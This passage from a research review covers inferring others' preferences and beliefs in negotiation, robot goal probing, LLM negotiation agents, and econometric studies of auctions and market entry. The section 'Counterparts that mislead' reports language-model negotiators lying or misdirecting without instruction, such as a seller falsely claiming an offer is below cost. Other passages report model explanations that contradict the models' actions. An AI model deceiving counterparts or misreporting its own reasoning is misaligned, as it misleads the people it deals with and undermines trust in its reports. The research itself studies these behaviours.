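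Ficici and Pfeffer prove that no two settings of these numbers produce the same behaviour over all possible offers. Some offers are so attractive that the proposer is sure the responder will accept them. The probability of acceptance is then practically 1, so the proposer's choices among these offers depend only on w₁ and w₂. A kind proposer still gives away some of its own gain, while one who was generous only for fear of refusal does not. Once the modeller knows the two weights, the proposer's choices among less attractive offers show how quickly it expects acceptance to become less likely.

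The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The proposer's utility is a weighted sum of the two gains.
- It believes that the responder accepts according to a logistic formula like the one above.
- It multiplies value by probability, so it is neither cautious nor fond of risk.
- The modeller can observe choices among all possible offers, including arbitrarily large ones.

The proof also covers only one type of proposer at a time, and different mixtures of types might still produce the same behaviour. A real game offers only about 40 to 400 trades, with limited gains, so beliefs that are identifiable in theory may still be hard to estimate.

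Ficici and Pfeffer fitted several versions of the model to 536 proposals by 69 people. The figures in the table are calculated from their measure of fit and show how many times more probable the actual proposals were, on average, under each version than under random guessing.

| What the model assumes about proposers | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|
| Each type has its own beliefs, which may be wrong | 2.56 times |
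| All types share the same beliefs, which may be wrong | 2.54 times |
| Their beliefs match how responders actually behave | 2.52 times |
| They do not reason about the responder | 1.80 times |
| They believe responders have the same preferences as themselves | 1.67 times |

Proposers clearly did not assume that responders shared their preferences. Ficici and Pfeffer conclude that proposers' beliefs were slightly wrong, but the evidence is weak, because the model that allowed wrong beliefs fitted only about 2% better than the one with correct beliefs (p = 0.07). In a representative fit, about two thirds of responders cared mainly about their own gain, while the rest put more weight on keeping the proposer's gain down. Roughly three quarters of proposers believed the two kinds were equally common, and the others believed nearly all responders cared mainly about their own gain.

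A cautious proposer might also make a generous offer just to avoid the risk of refusal. Ficici and Pfeffer raise this possibility, but their model has no term for caution, so anyone using it would have to attribute such an offer to kindness or a mistaken belief.

### When imitating people works better than exploiting them

A companion study, Ficici and Pfeffer's *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information* (2008), tested two ways of using such models. In this game, two proposers compete for one responder without seeing each other's chips. An imitating agent makes the offer a person would most likely make. A maximising agent predicts how the responder and the rival proposer will behave, then makes the offer with the highest expected gain for itself. The researchers recruited 59 new people and chose 45 starting positions where the two agents would behave differently.

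| Proposer | Offers accepted | Own total gain | Responders' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best imitating agent | 25.9 | 1,739 | 1,870 |
| People | 24.9 | 1,693 | 1,851 |
| Best maximising agent | 15.2 | 1,575 | 572 |

The numbers of accepted offers are fractions because the researchers averaged the results when several proposers made the same offer. The maximising agent did worse because its model, trained on an earlier group, overestimated how often the new people would accept aggressive offers. The imitating agent used the same model of the responder but rarely made such offers, so the error had little effect on its score. It still needed a good model of how people propose, since an imitating agent whose model left out the other players gained only 574 points.

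In Gal and colleagues' simpler game, by contrast, the agent that maximised its own expected score did better than people. Such an agent depends heavily on how accurately it predicts whether people will accept an offer, especially one that people seldom make.

### KBAgent and its database of other people

KBAgent, which Oshrat, Lin and Kraus introduced in 2009, negotiates several issues with people over several rounds. It uses the database method described earlier to predict which offers a person will accept. Its predecessor, QOAgent, uses a short list of possible utility functions.

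Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, describe how both agents negotiated with people in two scenarios. One was a job contract with 1,296 possible agreements, and the other was a dispute between England and Zimbabwe over a tobacco treaty, with 576 possible agreements. The experimenters gave each participant a utility function, and both sides knew which functions were possible but not which one the other had.

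Each agent took part in 33 sessions per scenario. KBAgent reached significantly better agreements for itself than QOAgent or people in the same role did. The review *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists KBAgent's advantage over people as significant in both roles, but QOAgent's as significant in only one.

The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the database. QOAgent often repeated the same offer, so KBAgent's designers also gave it a strategy of making concessions. In the job scenario, KBAgent made 5.9 offers per session and QOAgent 2.5, while people negotiating with each other made 7.0. KBAgent may have done better partly because it gave people more offers to choose from.

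An agent that followed the equilibrium strategy in these scenarios often failed to reach any agreement with people. People who negotiated with each other also ended up far from equilibrium. Their agreements averaged 453 points in the job scenario, where equilibrium would have given 569, and 327 in the tobacco scenario, where it would have given 817.

### People who stop at "good enough"

The models described so far assume that people weigh everything they care about at once, even if they sometimes make mistakes. Rosenfeld and Kraus tested a different account, *aspiration adaptation theory*, which the economist Reinhard Selten helped develop. In this theory, a person ranks her goals by urgency and sets a target for each. She pursues one goal at a time, stops when the result is good enough, and lowers a target that proves unrealistic.

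In one problem, a shopper looks for a television. Prices average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, each visit to another shop costs 15, and the shopper can always return to an earlier shop. The best strategy is to buy as soon as a price is below 789, however many shops the shopper has visited. None of the 53 people who described a strategy gave this rule. Five judges classified an average of 27.6 of the strategies as fitting the theory. In these strategies, the shopper looks for a price below some target but settles for the cheapest so far after a certain number of shops.

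Such a shopper would confuse a modeller who assumed optimal search. Suppose he passes up a television priced at 850, visits six more shops without finding a better price, and then goes back and buys it, with plenty of time left. If he were searching optimally, refusing 850 would imply that a visit costs him less than about 26, and accepting it later would imply that a visit costs more, so no fixed cost explains both decisions. The modeller could treat one of them as a mistake, but would then miss that the shopper had lowered his target and might do so again.

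In another problem, where people chose the price and quality of a monopolist's product, the judges found that 15 of 20 strategies fitted the theory. Most of these people dealt with the price before the quality.

The evidence from negotiations is less clear. People typically asked for more on one issue and gave way on another, changing about 1.3 issues in each direction per offer. Rosenfeld and Kraus take this as a sign that people pursue one goal at a time. But KBAgent and QOAgent, which use utility functions, changed a similar number of issues, so we cannot infer from the pattern which kind of reasoning produced it.

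How often people revised an issue was also a poor guide to its importance. In the tobacco scenario, the size of the fund accounted for half of the assigned utility, but people revised other issues more often. A modeller who assumed that people negotiate most actively over their most important issues would have underrated the fund. Frequency counting, which treats rarely revised issues as important, might have done better here.

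### Steering people towards revealing choices

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) describes a robot that tries to create situations in which a person must do something informative about her goal, instead of waiting for her to do so. The robot has a list of possible goals and, for each one, a set of policies that a person with that goal might follow. It looks for *critical decision points*, situations in which different goals would lead to different next actions.

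Suppose a robot is helping a person who is making either a salad or a stew. Both need kale, so the robot cannot tell which meal she is making when she fetches it. Once all the shared ingredients are on the table, she has to put the kale in either a bowl or a pan, and her choice reveals the meal. The robot can make this happen sooner by fetching the shared ingredients itself. It looks several moves ahead and favours actions that are useful for many meals and likely to lead to a revealing choice. After each of her actions, it updates the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule and plans again.

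The researchers simulated the preparation of 30 meals, which took 18.7 steps on average if neither side wasted any.

| How the robot chose its actions | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steered towards critical decision points, taking past actions into account | 0.70 |
| Maximised the information it expected to gain | 7.02 |
| Steered towards critical decision points, ignoring past actions | 9.46 |
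| Updated its beliefs and helped with the likeliest meal, without probing | 11.0 |

The full method therefore saved about ten steps per meal compared with passive observation. It did better partly because the robot's actions remained useful while the robot was still uncertain. The robots in the second and third rows also tried to draw out information, but they often fetched things the meal did not need, so probing alone does not explain the improvement.

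Ghose and colleagues also tested the method in a game of hide-and-seek with real robots. The seeker showed itself so that the hider would flee, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went next. It caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. A seeker that only chased the hider took 24 steps longer, and one that explored at random took 39 steps longer.

Programs played the people in the simulations, and one of the researchers played the person in the trials with real robots, so none of these experiments had independent human participants. The researchers also assumed that the person makes no mistakes, never changes goals and follows a policy on the robot's list. The results show that steering can work well under those assumptions, but the experiments did not test how often real people satisfy them.

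A person who notices the probe may stop behaving as the robot expects. A cook who wants help has a reason to cooperate, perhaps by picking up the most distinctive ingredient first, while a hider has a reason to mislead. Suppose hiders heading for the left corner turn left at a junction 90% of the time, and those heading for the right corner do so 10% of the time. If the two corners are equally likely, a left turn makes the left corner 90% likely. But if half of all hiders notice the probe and do the opposite of what they otherwise would, both groups turn left half the time, and the seeker can't infer anything from the turn. A seeker that ignored the possibility of deception would still be 90% confident, but would be wrong half the time.

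A hider who sets off in the wrong direction to mislead the seeker loses time and may get caught. A probe is therefore more reliable when a false response would leave the counterpart worse off, as with a binding choice between two contracts. Even then, a person may object to being tested. Someone who turns down a profitable trade because it seems unfair might also turn down one that looks like a trick, and the modeller could mistake that person's annoyance for a high reservation value.

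## Experiments with language-model agents

In most of the experiments so far, the modeller had only offers and actions to learn from. Agents built on language models can also talk to each other. A supplier's agent can write that delivery dates matter more to it than price. A modeller might otherwise need many bids to work this out, but the statement may be false. A modeller built on a language model also has broad knowledge from its training text, such as that people selling cars want high prices.

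### Inferring priorities from a conversation

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate 160 job offers and supplier contracts with five issues each. Each agent had a private table of points for the possible outcomes. A single model then read each transcript from one negotiator's position and estimated what the other side wanted, and the researchers compared its estimates with the true points.

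The model identified the counterpart's most important issue 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its stated confidence was almost the same when it was right (0.54 on average) as when it was wrong (0.52), so an agent could not have used it to decide which estimates to trust.

Its estimates of the counterpart's reservation value, which was 30 in every scenario, were also off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100. Describing the counterpart as senior instead of junior raised both the estimate and the error by about 1.1 points, so nearly all the estimates must have been too high. An agent that relied on them would offer more than it had to, and might give up on deals that the other side would have accepted.

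Part of the problem was that the model projected its own priorities onto the counterpart. Li and colleagues had the model read the same transcripts as an outsider with its own points at stake. It identified the counterpart's top issue 66.6% of the time when their priorities matched and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed. The transcripts were identical, so the difference came from the reader's preferences. Rewriting the counterpart's messages in a firmer or softer tone made a difference of only 5.3 percentage points.

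The model was better at predicting what its counterpart believed about its own priorities. It matched the counterpart's reported beliefs 72.5% of the time, although those beliefs were right only 51.2% of the time. Both estimates came from the same conversation, so two agents can agree about what one of them wants and both be wrong.

The negotiations ended in agreement 96.2% of the time. Each included an issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, but 76.6% of the deals did not include that outcome. A contract picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would have missed it about 75% of the time.

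### Turning statements into probabilities

A modeller can also use a language model only to interpret what the counterpart says, and leave the inference to Bayes' rule. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, added statements to Hindriks and Tykhonov's method of learning from bids. The language model turns each statement into a target, such as an issue or a comparison between two options, and a stance, such as "prefer" or "oppose". The probability that a counterpart says it cares about issue x is then

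weight of issue x / sum of all the weights.

The modeller multiplies this by the probability of the counterpart's bid under the same hypothesis and updates as before.

Suppose there are two issues, A and B, and the more important one has a weight of 2/3. The counterpart is twice as likely to say that A matters to it if A really is more important. After hearing the counterpart say this, a modeller that started out undecided is 67% sure that A matters more.

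Konishi and colleagues tested the method on a negotiation about building a sports facility, with six parties and five issues. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. GPT-4.1 played all the parties, in 500 negotiations per method. In one version only the party leading the negotiation estimated the others' preferences, and in the other every party did. Without any explicit estimates, all six parties agreed 37% of the time.

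| Source of the estimates | All six agree, leader estimates | All six agree, everyone estimates | Leader's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, bids and statements | 46% | 62% | 159 |
| Bayes' rule, bids only | 45% | 56% | 189 |
| Language model's direct estimates | 40% | 32% | 163 |

Statements improved the accuracy of the estimates for four of the five other parties but reduced it for the mayor. They noticeably raised the agreement rate only when everyone used the method. The language model's direct estimates were, on average, nearly as accurate as the full method's, but agreement was less common when everyone used them than when nobody made explicit estimates. Accurate estimates were therefore not enough to produce good proposals.

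The method assumes that statements are broadly truthful. In the example with two issues, each time a counterpart falsely says A matters to it, the odds in favour of A double, reaching 1,024 to 1 after ten repetitions unless its bids favour the other issue. Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a reliability parameter that gives statements less weight when they don't fit the counterpart's bids. That would help against careless liars, but not against the bluffer described earlier, whose bids support the false claim.

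### Knowing what the buyer wants without gaining from it

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could use knowledge of the other side's priorities by giving some of them that information at the start. The agents negotiated car purchases with ten terms, including price, delivery time, model and warranty. Each agent's utility was a hidden weighted sum of the contract's features, with new random weights in every trial. Informed agents received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible, without the exact weights. The researchers prompted these agents to use the critical items as leverage and to offer the other side just enough to get it to accept.

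The researchers ran 100 trials per condition with Qwen3-235B. In the table, a utility of 0 is the agent's reservation value and a utility of 1 is the value of its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Failed negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
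| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average result by 0.069, which is more than three standard errors. The seller's loss and the rise in failed negotiations are each under two standard errors, so chance could explain either. If the averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's second experiment, the buyer's gain disappears when failed negotiations count as zero. The buyer then averages about 0.56 whether or not the seller is told, and the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 when the seller is told.

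With DeepSeek-R1, informing only the seller again raised the buyer's utility, this time by 0.070. The seller's utility fell by only 0.016, and failed negotiations did not increase. The seller did not benefit from the information with either model.

Cosentino and colleagues had another language model read each agent's reasoning text and extract its beliefs about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction. Informed agents reached an accuracy above roughly 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation, though sellers got there more slowly than buyers. Their prompts listed the other side's priorities, so this result shows that they took in the list, not that they could have inferred it. Uninformed agents had to infer the priorities and still beat chance. Some of that success may have come from general knowledge,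 because buyers in this experiment always wanted a lower price and sellers a higher one.

### Concessions without a return

To find out where the information went to waste, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same agent's previous one. The first measure, concession, is

c = sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the features the agent mentions,

where d is +1 or −1 according to the direction the agent thinks the other side prefers, and Δ is the change in its offer. The second, own gain, is

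g = average of s × Δ over the agent's own most important features,

where s is the direction the agent itself prefers.

Suppose a seller cares most about a high price, a low trade-in allowance for the buyer's old car, and a late delivery date. The seller thinks the buyer wants a lower price, so it cuts the price by 10% of its range. Its concession is 0.10 and its own gain is −0.10/3, or about −0.03. If it also cuts the trade-in allowance by 25% of its range, its own gain becomes (−0.10 + 0.25)/3 = 0.05, and it has asked for something in return.

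In the experiment, own gain was usually near zero or negative when agents made concessions, and the drop was clearest for the informed side. The measure misses trades in which one side concedes something now and the other reciprocates in its next offer, but the final contracts also suggest that sellers conceded things for little in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got an average price within $1,000 of what other sellers got. Across deals for one type of car, the opening price strongly predicted the final price, while the weights that the two sides put on price had little relation to it.

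Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix this by having each agent write down, before every offer, something to concede, something to demand and a package combining the two. Among informed Qwen agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to the Pareto frontier. In one negotiation, the buyer and seller each proposed a package that made sense on its own, but the seller's undid the buyer's. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

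The prompts may have encouraged agents to give in. The researchers told both sides that making a deal was important and that any deal above the reservation value was better than none, and they set that value to match the worst feasible contract. Both models also date from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist.

### When information does pay

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, all at low reasoning effort. In one experiment, two copies of a model traded two goods. Each agent knew either how the other ranked the goods or exactly how much the other valued each unit.

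Suppose each of two agents holds two units of the good the other wants, and values each unit of the good it wants at 80 and each unit of the good it holds at 20. If they swap two units for two, each gains 120. If one agent instead gives one unit and receives two, it gains 140 and the other gains 40. An agent that knows the exact values can work out that the other still gains from this worse deal.

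GPT-6 Sol behaved similarly. Its copies achieved 97.7% of the largest possible total gain with rankings alone and 90.8% with exact values. In markets where the agent that moved second had more room to exploit the other, exact values raised that agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total and lowered the other agent's by 22.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 showed the same pattern. But Claude Sonnet 5 used the exact values to find better trades. Its total rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, and both sides gained.

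Both agents received the exact values in that experiment. To test one-sided information, Erdogan and colleagues used an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. All six knew the ranking of the buyers by value and of the sellers by cost. Giving the exact figures only to the sellers raised the sellers' share of the gains in all four models tested, and giving them only to the buyers lowered it.

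This conflicts with the car negotiations and with a study of bargaining over a single price. In that study, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents exchanged messages and simultaneous offers for up to six rounds. With each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the side that knew only its own reservation price did better than the side that knew both. Uninformed buyers got 58% to 70% of the gains, and uninformed sellers 62% to 68%. The paper attributes this to the uninformed side opening with an ambitious price and the informed side moving towards it. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a user's behalf, therefore uses a scripted counterpart. If the agent reveals its reservation value, the script offers exactly that value and does not change its offer.

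The older GPT-5.1 exploited exact values in Erdogan and colleagues' trading game much as GPT-6 Sol did, so newer models alone do not explain the conflict. The instructions also differed. Erdogan and colleagues told agents to calculate the other side's gain from every serious candidate trade and said that reaching agreement quickly was not a goal.

The number of moves may also matter. An agent in a one-shot auction can profit from information by choosing one price well, while an agent in a long conversation has to keep to its plan as the other side pushes back. In Erdogan and colleagues' price bargaining, a seller that made the only offer did better with all ten models when it alone was informed than when both sides knew only whether a profitable price existed. The pattern varied more between models in longer conversations. No experiment has yet varied the instructions, the number of moves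 and the model separately, so this explanation remains a guess.

The studies' results agree more closely for complicated contracts. Information brought the car deals closer to the Pareto frontier, and when there were ten goods to trade, all ten models tested by Erdogan and colleagues proposed better deals when given exact values than when given rankings.

### Counterparts that mislead

Language models often mislead each other about their limits without being told to. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the informed agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. The five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. The uninformed agents scored 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, slightly more trusting than the scale's midpoint.

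When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to sell for profit, it got higher prices, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. One trained version sold at an average price above the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyer lost money. A modeller that assumed the buyer was rational would have overestimated, from these purchases, how much the goods were worth to the buyer.

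A false statement can also prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, the item cost a Claude Sonnet 5 seller $22.40 and was worth $26.60 to a GPT-5.1 buyer. The buyer offered $25. The seller noted in its private reasoning that this would be profitable, but replied that $25 was below its cost. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably a little above $25 and raised its offer to $26, which would have left it a gain of only 60 cents. The seller refused again, and the negotiation ended without a deal.

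A counterpart can mislead without stating anything false. In an experiment from *Trilemma* (2026), an agent represents Alice, who privately wants to avoid a meeting with Bob. George offers a meeting that would give her an excuse. GPT-5.6 Sol made a deceptive statement in 8 of 10 runs, typically by citing George's meeting as the reason. When Alice did not want to avoid Bob, agents usually suggested moving George's meeting instead. Kimi K3 rarely used the excuse, but when agents had to invent their own reason, every Kimi K3 agent made a false claim or misdirected Bob. A modeller that learned how a counterpart deceives in one situation could therefore mispredict what it does in another.

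In Li and colleagues' negotiations, agents allowed to misrepresent their priorities wasted 21.6% of the available joint value, and agents told to be truthful wasted 19.5%. This difference is small and could be due to chance. Since agents told to be truthful wasted nearly as much, lying could not have been the main cause of the waste.

### An agent's behaviour and its owner's goals

When an agent bargains for someone else, its behaviour reflects its instructions as well as its owner's interests. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations between language models, with prompts that told the agents how costly delay was. The stated cost of delay accounted for 90% of the variation in how the two sides divided the gains that could be explained by the factors the researchers varied. A firm that urgently needs parts can tell its agent to act as if it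 could wait, and a modeller observing the agent would then infer the patience described in the prompt rather than the firm's own.

The split of gains also depends on the model. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A modeller that knows which company's model it faces therefore has some useful knowledge before the first offer. Without that knowledge, it could mistake the counterpart's habit for a high reservation value.

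Even acceptances are less reliable evidence than they would be from a rational agent. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Erdogan and colleagues found 13 cases in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have left it worse off than no deal. In 11 of them, it recommended refusing in its written explanation. A model's explanation can therefore contradict its action, which is also a reason for caution about the beliefs that Cosentino and colleagues extracted from reasoning text.

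### Predicting moves in rock-paper-scissors

Language models do better when they only have to find a pattern in the counterpart's moves. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 411 people in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move, 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat these programs more often than people did, mainly because they found the rule sooner, but people eventually reached a similar win rate. The smaller GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on.

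Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to find short programs that predicted each player's choices. The simplest program that fitted the people well counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models kept a three-by-three table of how often one move followed another, and the program for GPT-5.1 kept a 27-entry table.

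The larger table can make predictions much more accurate. Suppose an opponent usually goes from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors back to rock. It plays each move a third of the time, so a player can't predict the next move from how often each one appears, but can usually predict it by counting which move follows which. The fitted programs match the behaviour but may not describe what happens inside the models.

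These results are compatible with the hide-and-seek experiment described at the start, in which GPT-5.4 estimated its opponent's beliefs less accurately than a constant guess would have. A rock-paper-scissors player needs to predict only the opponent's next move. The payoffs are known, and the player never has to work out what the opponent wants or believes.

All the players did worse against programs that were learning to predict them. A player can exploit such an opponent by working out what it will predict and then doing something else, but none of the fitted programs included a step for estimating the opponent's predictions.

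## Market records: inferring goals outside the laboratory

Market records can cover far more decisions than an experiment, and the firms and people who made those decisions had their own money at stake. But nobody assigned them a utility function, so a modeller can rarely check estimates of their goals against their actual goals.

Researchers rarely have detailed data on firms' costs, but they did for suppliers in the Texas electricity market. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2019) describes how Hortaçsu and Puller used these data to calculate what each supplier would bid in equilibrium, then compared this with its actual bids. Large suppliers responded well to their competitors' behaviour. Small suppliers raised their asking prices too steeply for additional power, so they sold little even when selling more would have been profitable.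 A modeller who saw only the bids and assumed equilibrium would have overestimated the small suppliers' costs. After interviewing traders, Hortaçsu and Puller concluded that the small firms were probably just less skilled at bidding.

### What an advertiser's bids reveal

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer bidders' values without assuming equilibrium. They study Bing's auctions for advertising space next to search results. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the search engine ranks the ads by the bid multiplied by a score for the ad. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The modeller wants to know v, the value of a click to the advertiser. The bid does not reveal v directly, because an advertiser may do better by bidding less than v and taking a cheaper position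 with fewer clicks.

Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that advertisers learn to bid reasonably well. An advertiser's *regret* is how much more it would have earned on average from the best fixed bid, chosen in hindsight, if everyone else's bids had stayed the same. Many simple learning algorithms achieve low regret without predicting what rivals will do. If bidding is stable and no bidder has any regret, the bidders are in a Nash equilibrium.

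The modeller has records of the auctions, so it can calculate what any other fixed bid would have brought. A value v fits the record with regret of at most ε if, for every alternative bid,

v × ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε,

where ΔP is the number of extra clicks from the alternative and ΔC is the extra cost. Both are negative for a bid that would have brought fewer clicks.

Suppose two advertisers each got 100 clicks a day for $80. One kept its bid steady and the other experimented. For simplicity, the modeller considers only two alternatives for each advertiser.

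| | Steady advertiser | Experimenting advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fixed bid | 20 more clicks for $30 more | 20 more clicks for $20 more |
| Lower fixed bid | 30 fewer clicks for $30 less | 30 fewer clicks for $45 less |
| Values that fit with no regret | $1.00 to $1.50 | None |
| Values that fit with regret of up to $6 a day | $0.80 to $1.80 | $1.30 |

The steady advertiser would have gained from the higher bid if a click were worth more than $1.50 to it, and from the lower bid if a click were worth less than $1.00. For the experimenting advertiser, the same reasoning gives a value of at most $1.00 and at least $1.50, which is impossible, so it must have made some costly mistakes. Each sequence of bids is therefore consistent with a set of value and regret pairs. Considering more alternative bids can narrow the set.

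Dropping the equilibrium assumption requires hardly any extra data. With N sampled auctions, the error in the estimated set shrinks at least as fast as (log N / N)^(1/3) under mild conditions, while the error of an earlier method that assumed equilibrium shrinks as (1/N)^(1/3).

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertising accounts from one industry over one week. They chose accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, because software was probably making the changes. For each ad, they picked the value that gave the smallest regret as a share of the profit from the best fixed bid. For the experimenting advertiser above, that value is $1.30, and the regret is about 11% of that profit.

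About 30% of the ads in each account had practically no regret or negative regret. Regret can be negative when an advertiser adapts to changing conditions and does better than any fixed bid would have. Regret for the other ads was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%, which Nekipelov and colleagues take as a sign that the software was still learning. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the inferred value of a click.

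The 60% figure depends on the method, and nobody can check it against what the clicks were worth to these advertisers. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) points out that choosing the smallest relative regret favours larger values, because the same loss is a smaller share of a larger profit. If the inferred values are too high, advertisers bid more than 60% of their true values. The method also assumes that a click's value stays the same all week and that advertisers maximise profit. Suppose the steady advertiser had a budget of $80 a day. It would have turned down the extra clicks even if each were worth $3, and the modeller would wrongly conclude that a click was worth at most $1.50.

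### Separating payoffs from beliefs

A restaurant chain that opens a store is committed for much longer than an advertiser who tries a new bid and can change it an hour later, so the chain has to rely more on its beliefs about what rivals will do. Economists usually assume that such beliefs are correct. Aguirregabiria and Jeon (2018) note in *Firms' Beliefs and Learning* that this assumption also lets the modeller identify what firms believe.

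The early years of fast food in the United Kingdom are hard to reconcile with that assumption. According to Aguirregabiria, Burger King was much less likely to open a store in a market where it already had stores, but the number of McDonald's stores there made almost no difference. McDonald's did respond to Burger King's stores. Standard equilibrium models in which the chains compete for customers cannot explain this pattern. Competition from McDonald's may have done Burger King little harm, or Burger King may have misjudged what McDonald's would do.

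Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, developed a method that allows for wrong beliefs. Their 2012 working paper sets out the two restrictions that separate beliefs from payoffs in this case. The first is that the stores a rival had last year affect a chain's profit this year only by affecting what the rival is likely to do now, since it has already paid to open them. The second is that a chain's beliefs are correct in markets close to the rival's existing stores, though they may be wrong in markets further away.

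Suppose there are four kinds of town, which differ only in where McDonald's had stores last year. The modeller uses how often Burger King opens stores in each kind of town to estimate its expected profit.

| Kind of town | Actual chance that McDonald's operates there | Burger King's expected profit | Burger King's belief about that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (near McDonald's stores) | 0.3 | 7 | 0.3 (assumed correct) |
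| B (near McDonald's stores) | 0.7 | 3 | 0.7 (assumed correct) |
| C (far away) | 0.2 | 6 | 0.4 (inferred) |
| D (far away) | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 (inferred) |

From A to B, the chance of competition rises by 0.4 and expected profit falls by 4. A store must therefore be worth 10 without competition and 0 with it. Given these payoffs, an expected profit of 6 in C implies that Burger King put the chance of competition there at 0.4, and an expected profit of 5 in D implies 0.5. Burger King was too pessimistic about C and too optimistic about D.

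A modeller who assumed that all four beliefs were correct, and fitted a straight line to the expected profits, would conclude that competition costs Burger King only about 4.2. The modeller would then take Burger King's weak response to McDonald's as evidence that it had little to lose. But the modeller can test the assumption, because the four points would lie on a straight line if all the beliefs were correct, and they do not.

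Aguirregabiria and Magesan found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. When they assumed correct beliefs, the estimated effect of competition was substantially smaller, as in the example.

These conclusions depend on the two restrictions. If last year's McDonald's stores had given local people a taste for burgers, the stores would have raised Burger King's profits directly, and the method could mistake this effect for a wrong belief. Burger King may also have been wrong about markets close to McDonald's stores. Aguirregabiria and Magesan note that a modeller could instead use data on firms' stated beliefs, if such data exist.

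Unobserved differences between markets can also hide the effects of competition. If two chains both prefer towns with high demand, and the modeller cannot observe demand, each will seem unconcerned about the other's presence. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) cites two studies of other industries in which the estimated effects of competition were strongly biased towards zero until the researchers accounted for such differences.

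A modeller also has to decide how much each firm knew. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) studies which US markets burger chains entered. With no assumption about what the chains knew, the set of payoffs that fitted the data was too large to be informative. The researchers then assumed that McDonald's knew the hidden part of its own profits in each market, but assumed nothing about Burger King's information. For most of the factors they considered, this was enough to determine whether the factor made entry more or less attractive.

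Beliefs can also change while payoffs stay the same. Aguirregabiria describes a study of the electricity market in the United Kingdom after deregulation. Firms' bids varied widely and changed often in the first year, became much more similar in the next, and were very stable after three years. Demand and costs hardly changed, so the researchers attributed the shift in bidding to firms learning about each other. A modeller who inferred costs from the first year's bids could have mistaken differences in beliefs for differences in costs.

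### What has to change before payoffs can be told apart

Correct beliefs would not be enough to identify payoffs. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* explains that researchers cannot use behaviour alone to separate the cost of opening a store, the yearly fixed cost of keeping it open and the money the owner gets when it closes.

Suppose a chain values next year's money at 90% of this year's. In one case, it pays £100,000 to open a store, has no fixed costs and sells the site for £60,000 when it closes the store. In the other, it pays £46,000 to open the store, pays £6,000 for each further year the store stays open and gets nothing when it closes. The two cases differ only by potential shaping, so the chain opens and closes stores at the same times in both.

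Researchers usually assume that one of the three amounts is zero. For a single firm, this assumption does not affect predictions about a subsidy of known size. But it can lead to wrong predictions about the effects of a change in the discount factor or in how the market develops, and even the predicted direction may be wrong. With several firms, predictions about a subsidy can also fail, because the subsidised firm's rivals will react, and their reaction depends on payoffs that the data do not determine.

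Liu and Lin (2026) ask in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* what must change for a modeller to distinguish such payoffs. If the modeller does not restrict how payoffs depend on rivals' actions, two things must change while the payoffs stay the same.

The transition probabilities must change, as in the single-agent case. If a fifth of all stores began to fail each year, leaving nothing to sell, the chain that expected £60,000 for its site would lose more than the chain that expected nothing. The two could then make different decisions about opening stores.

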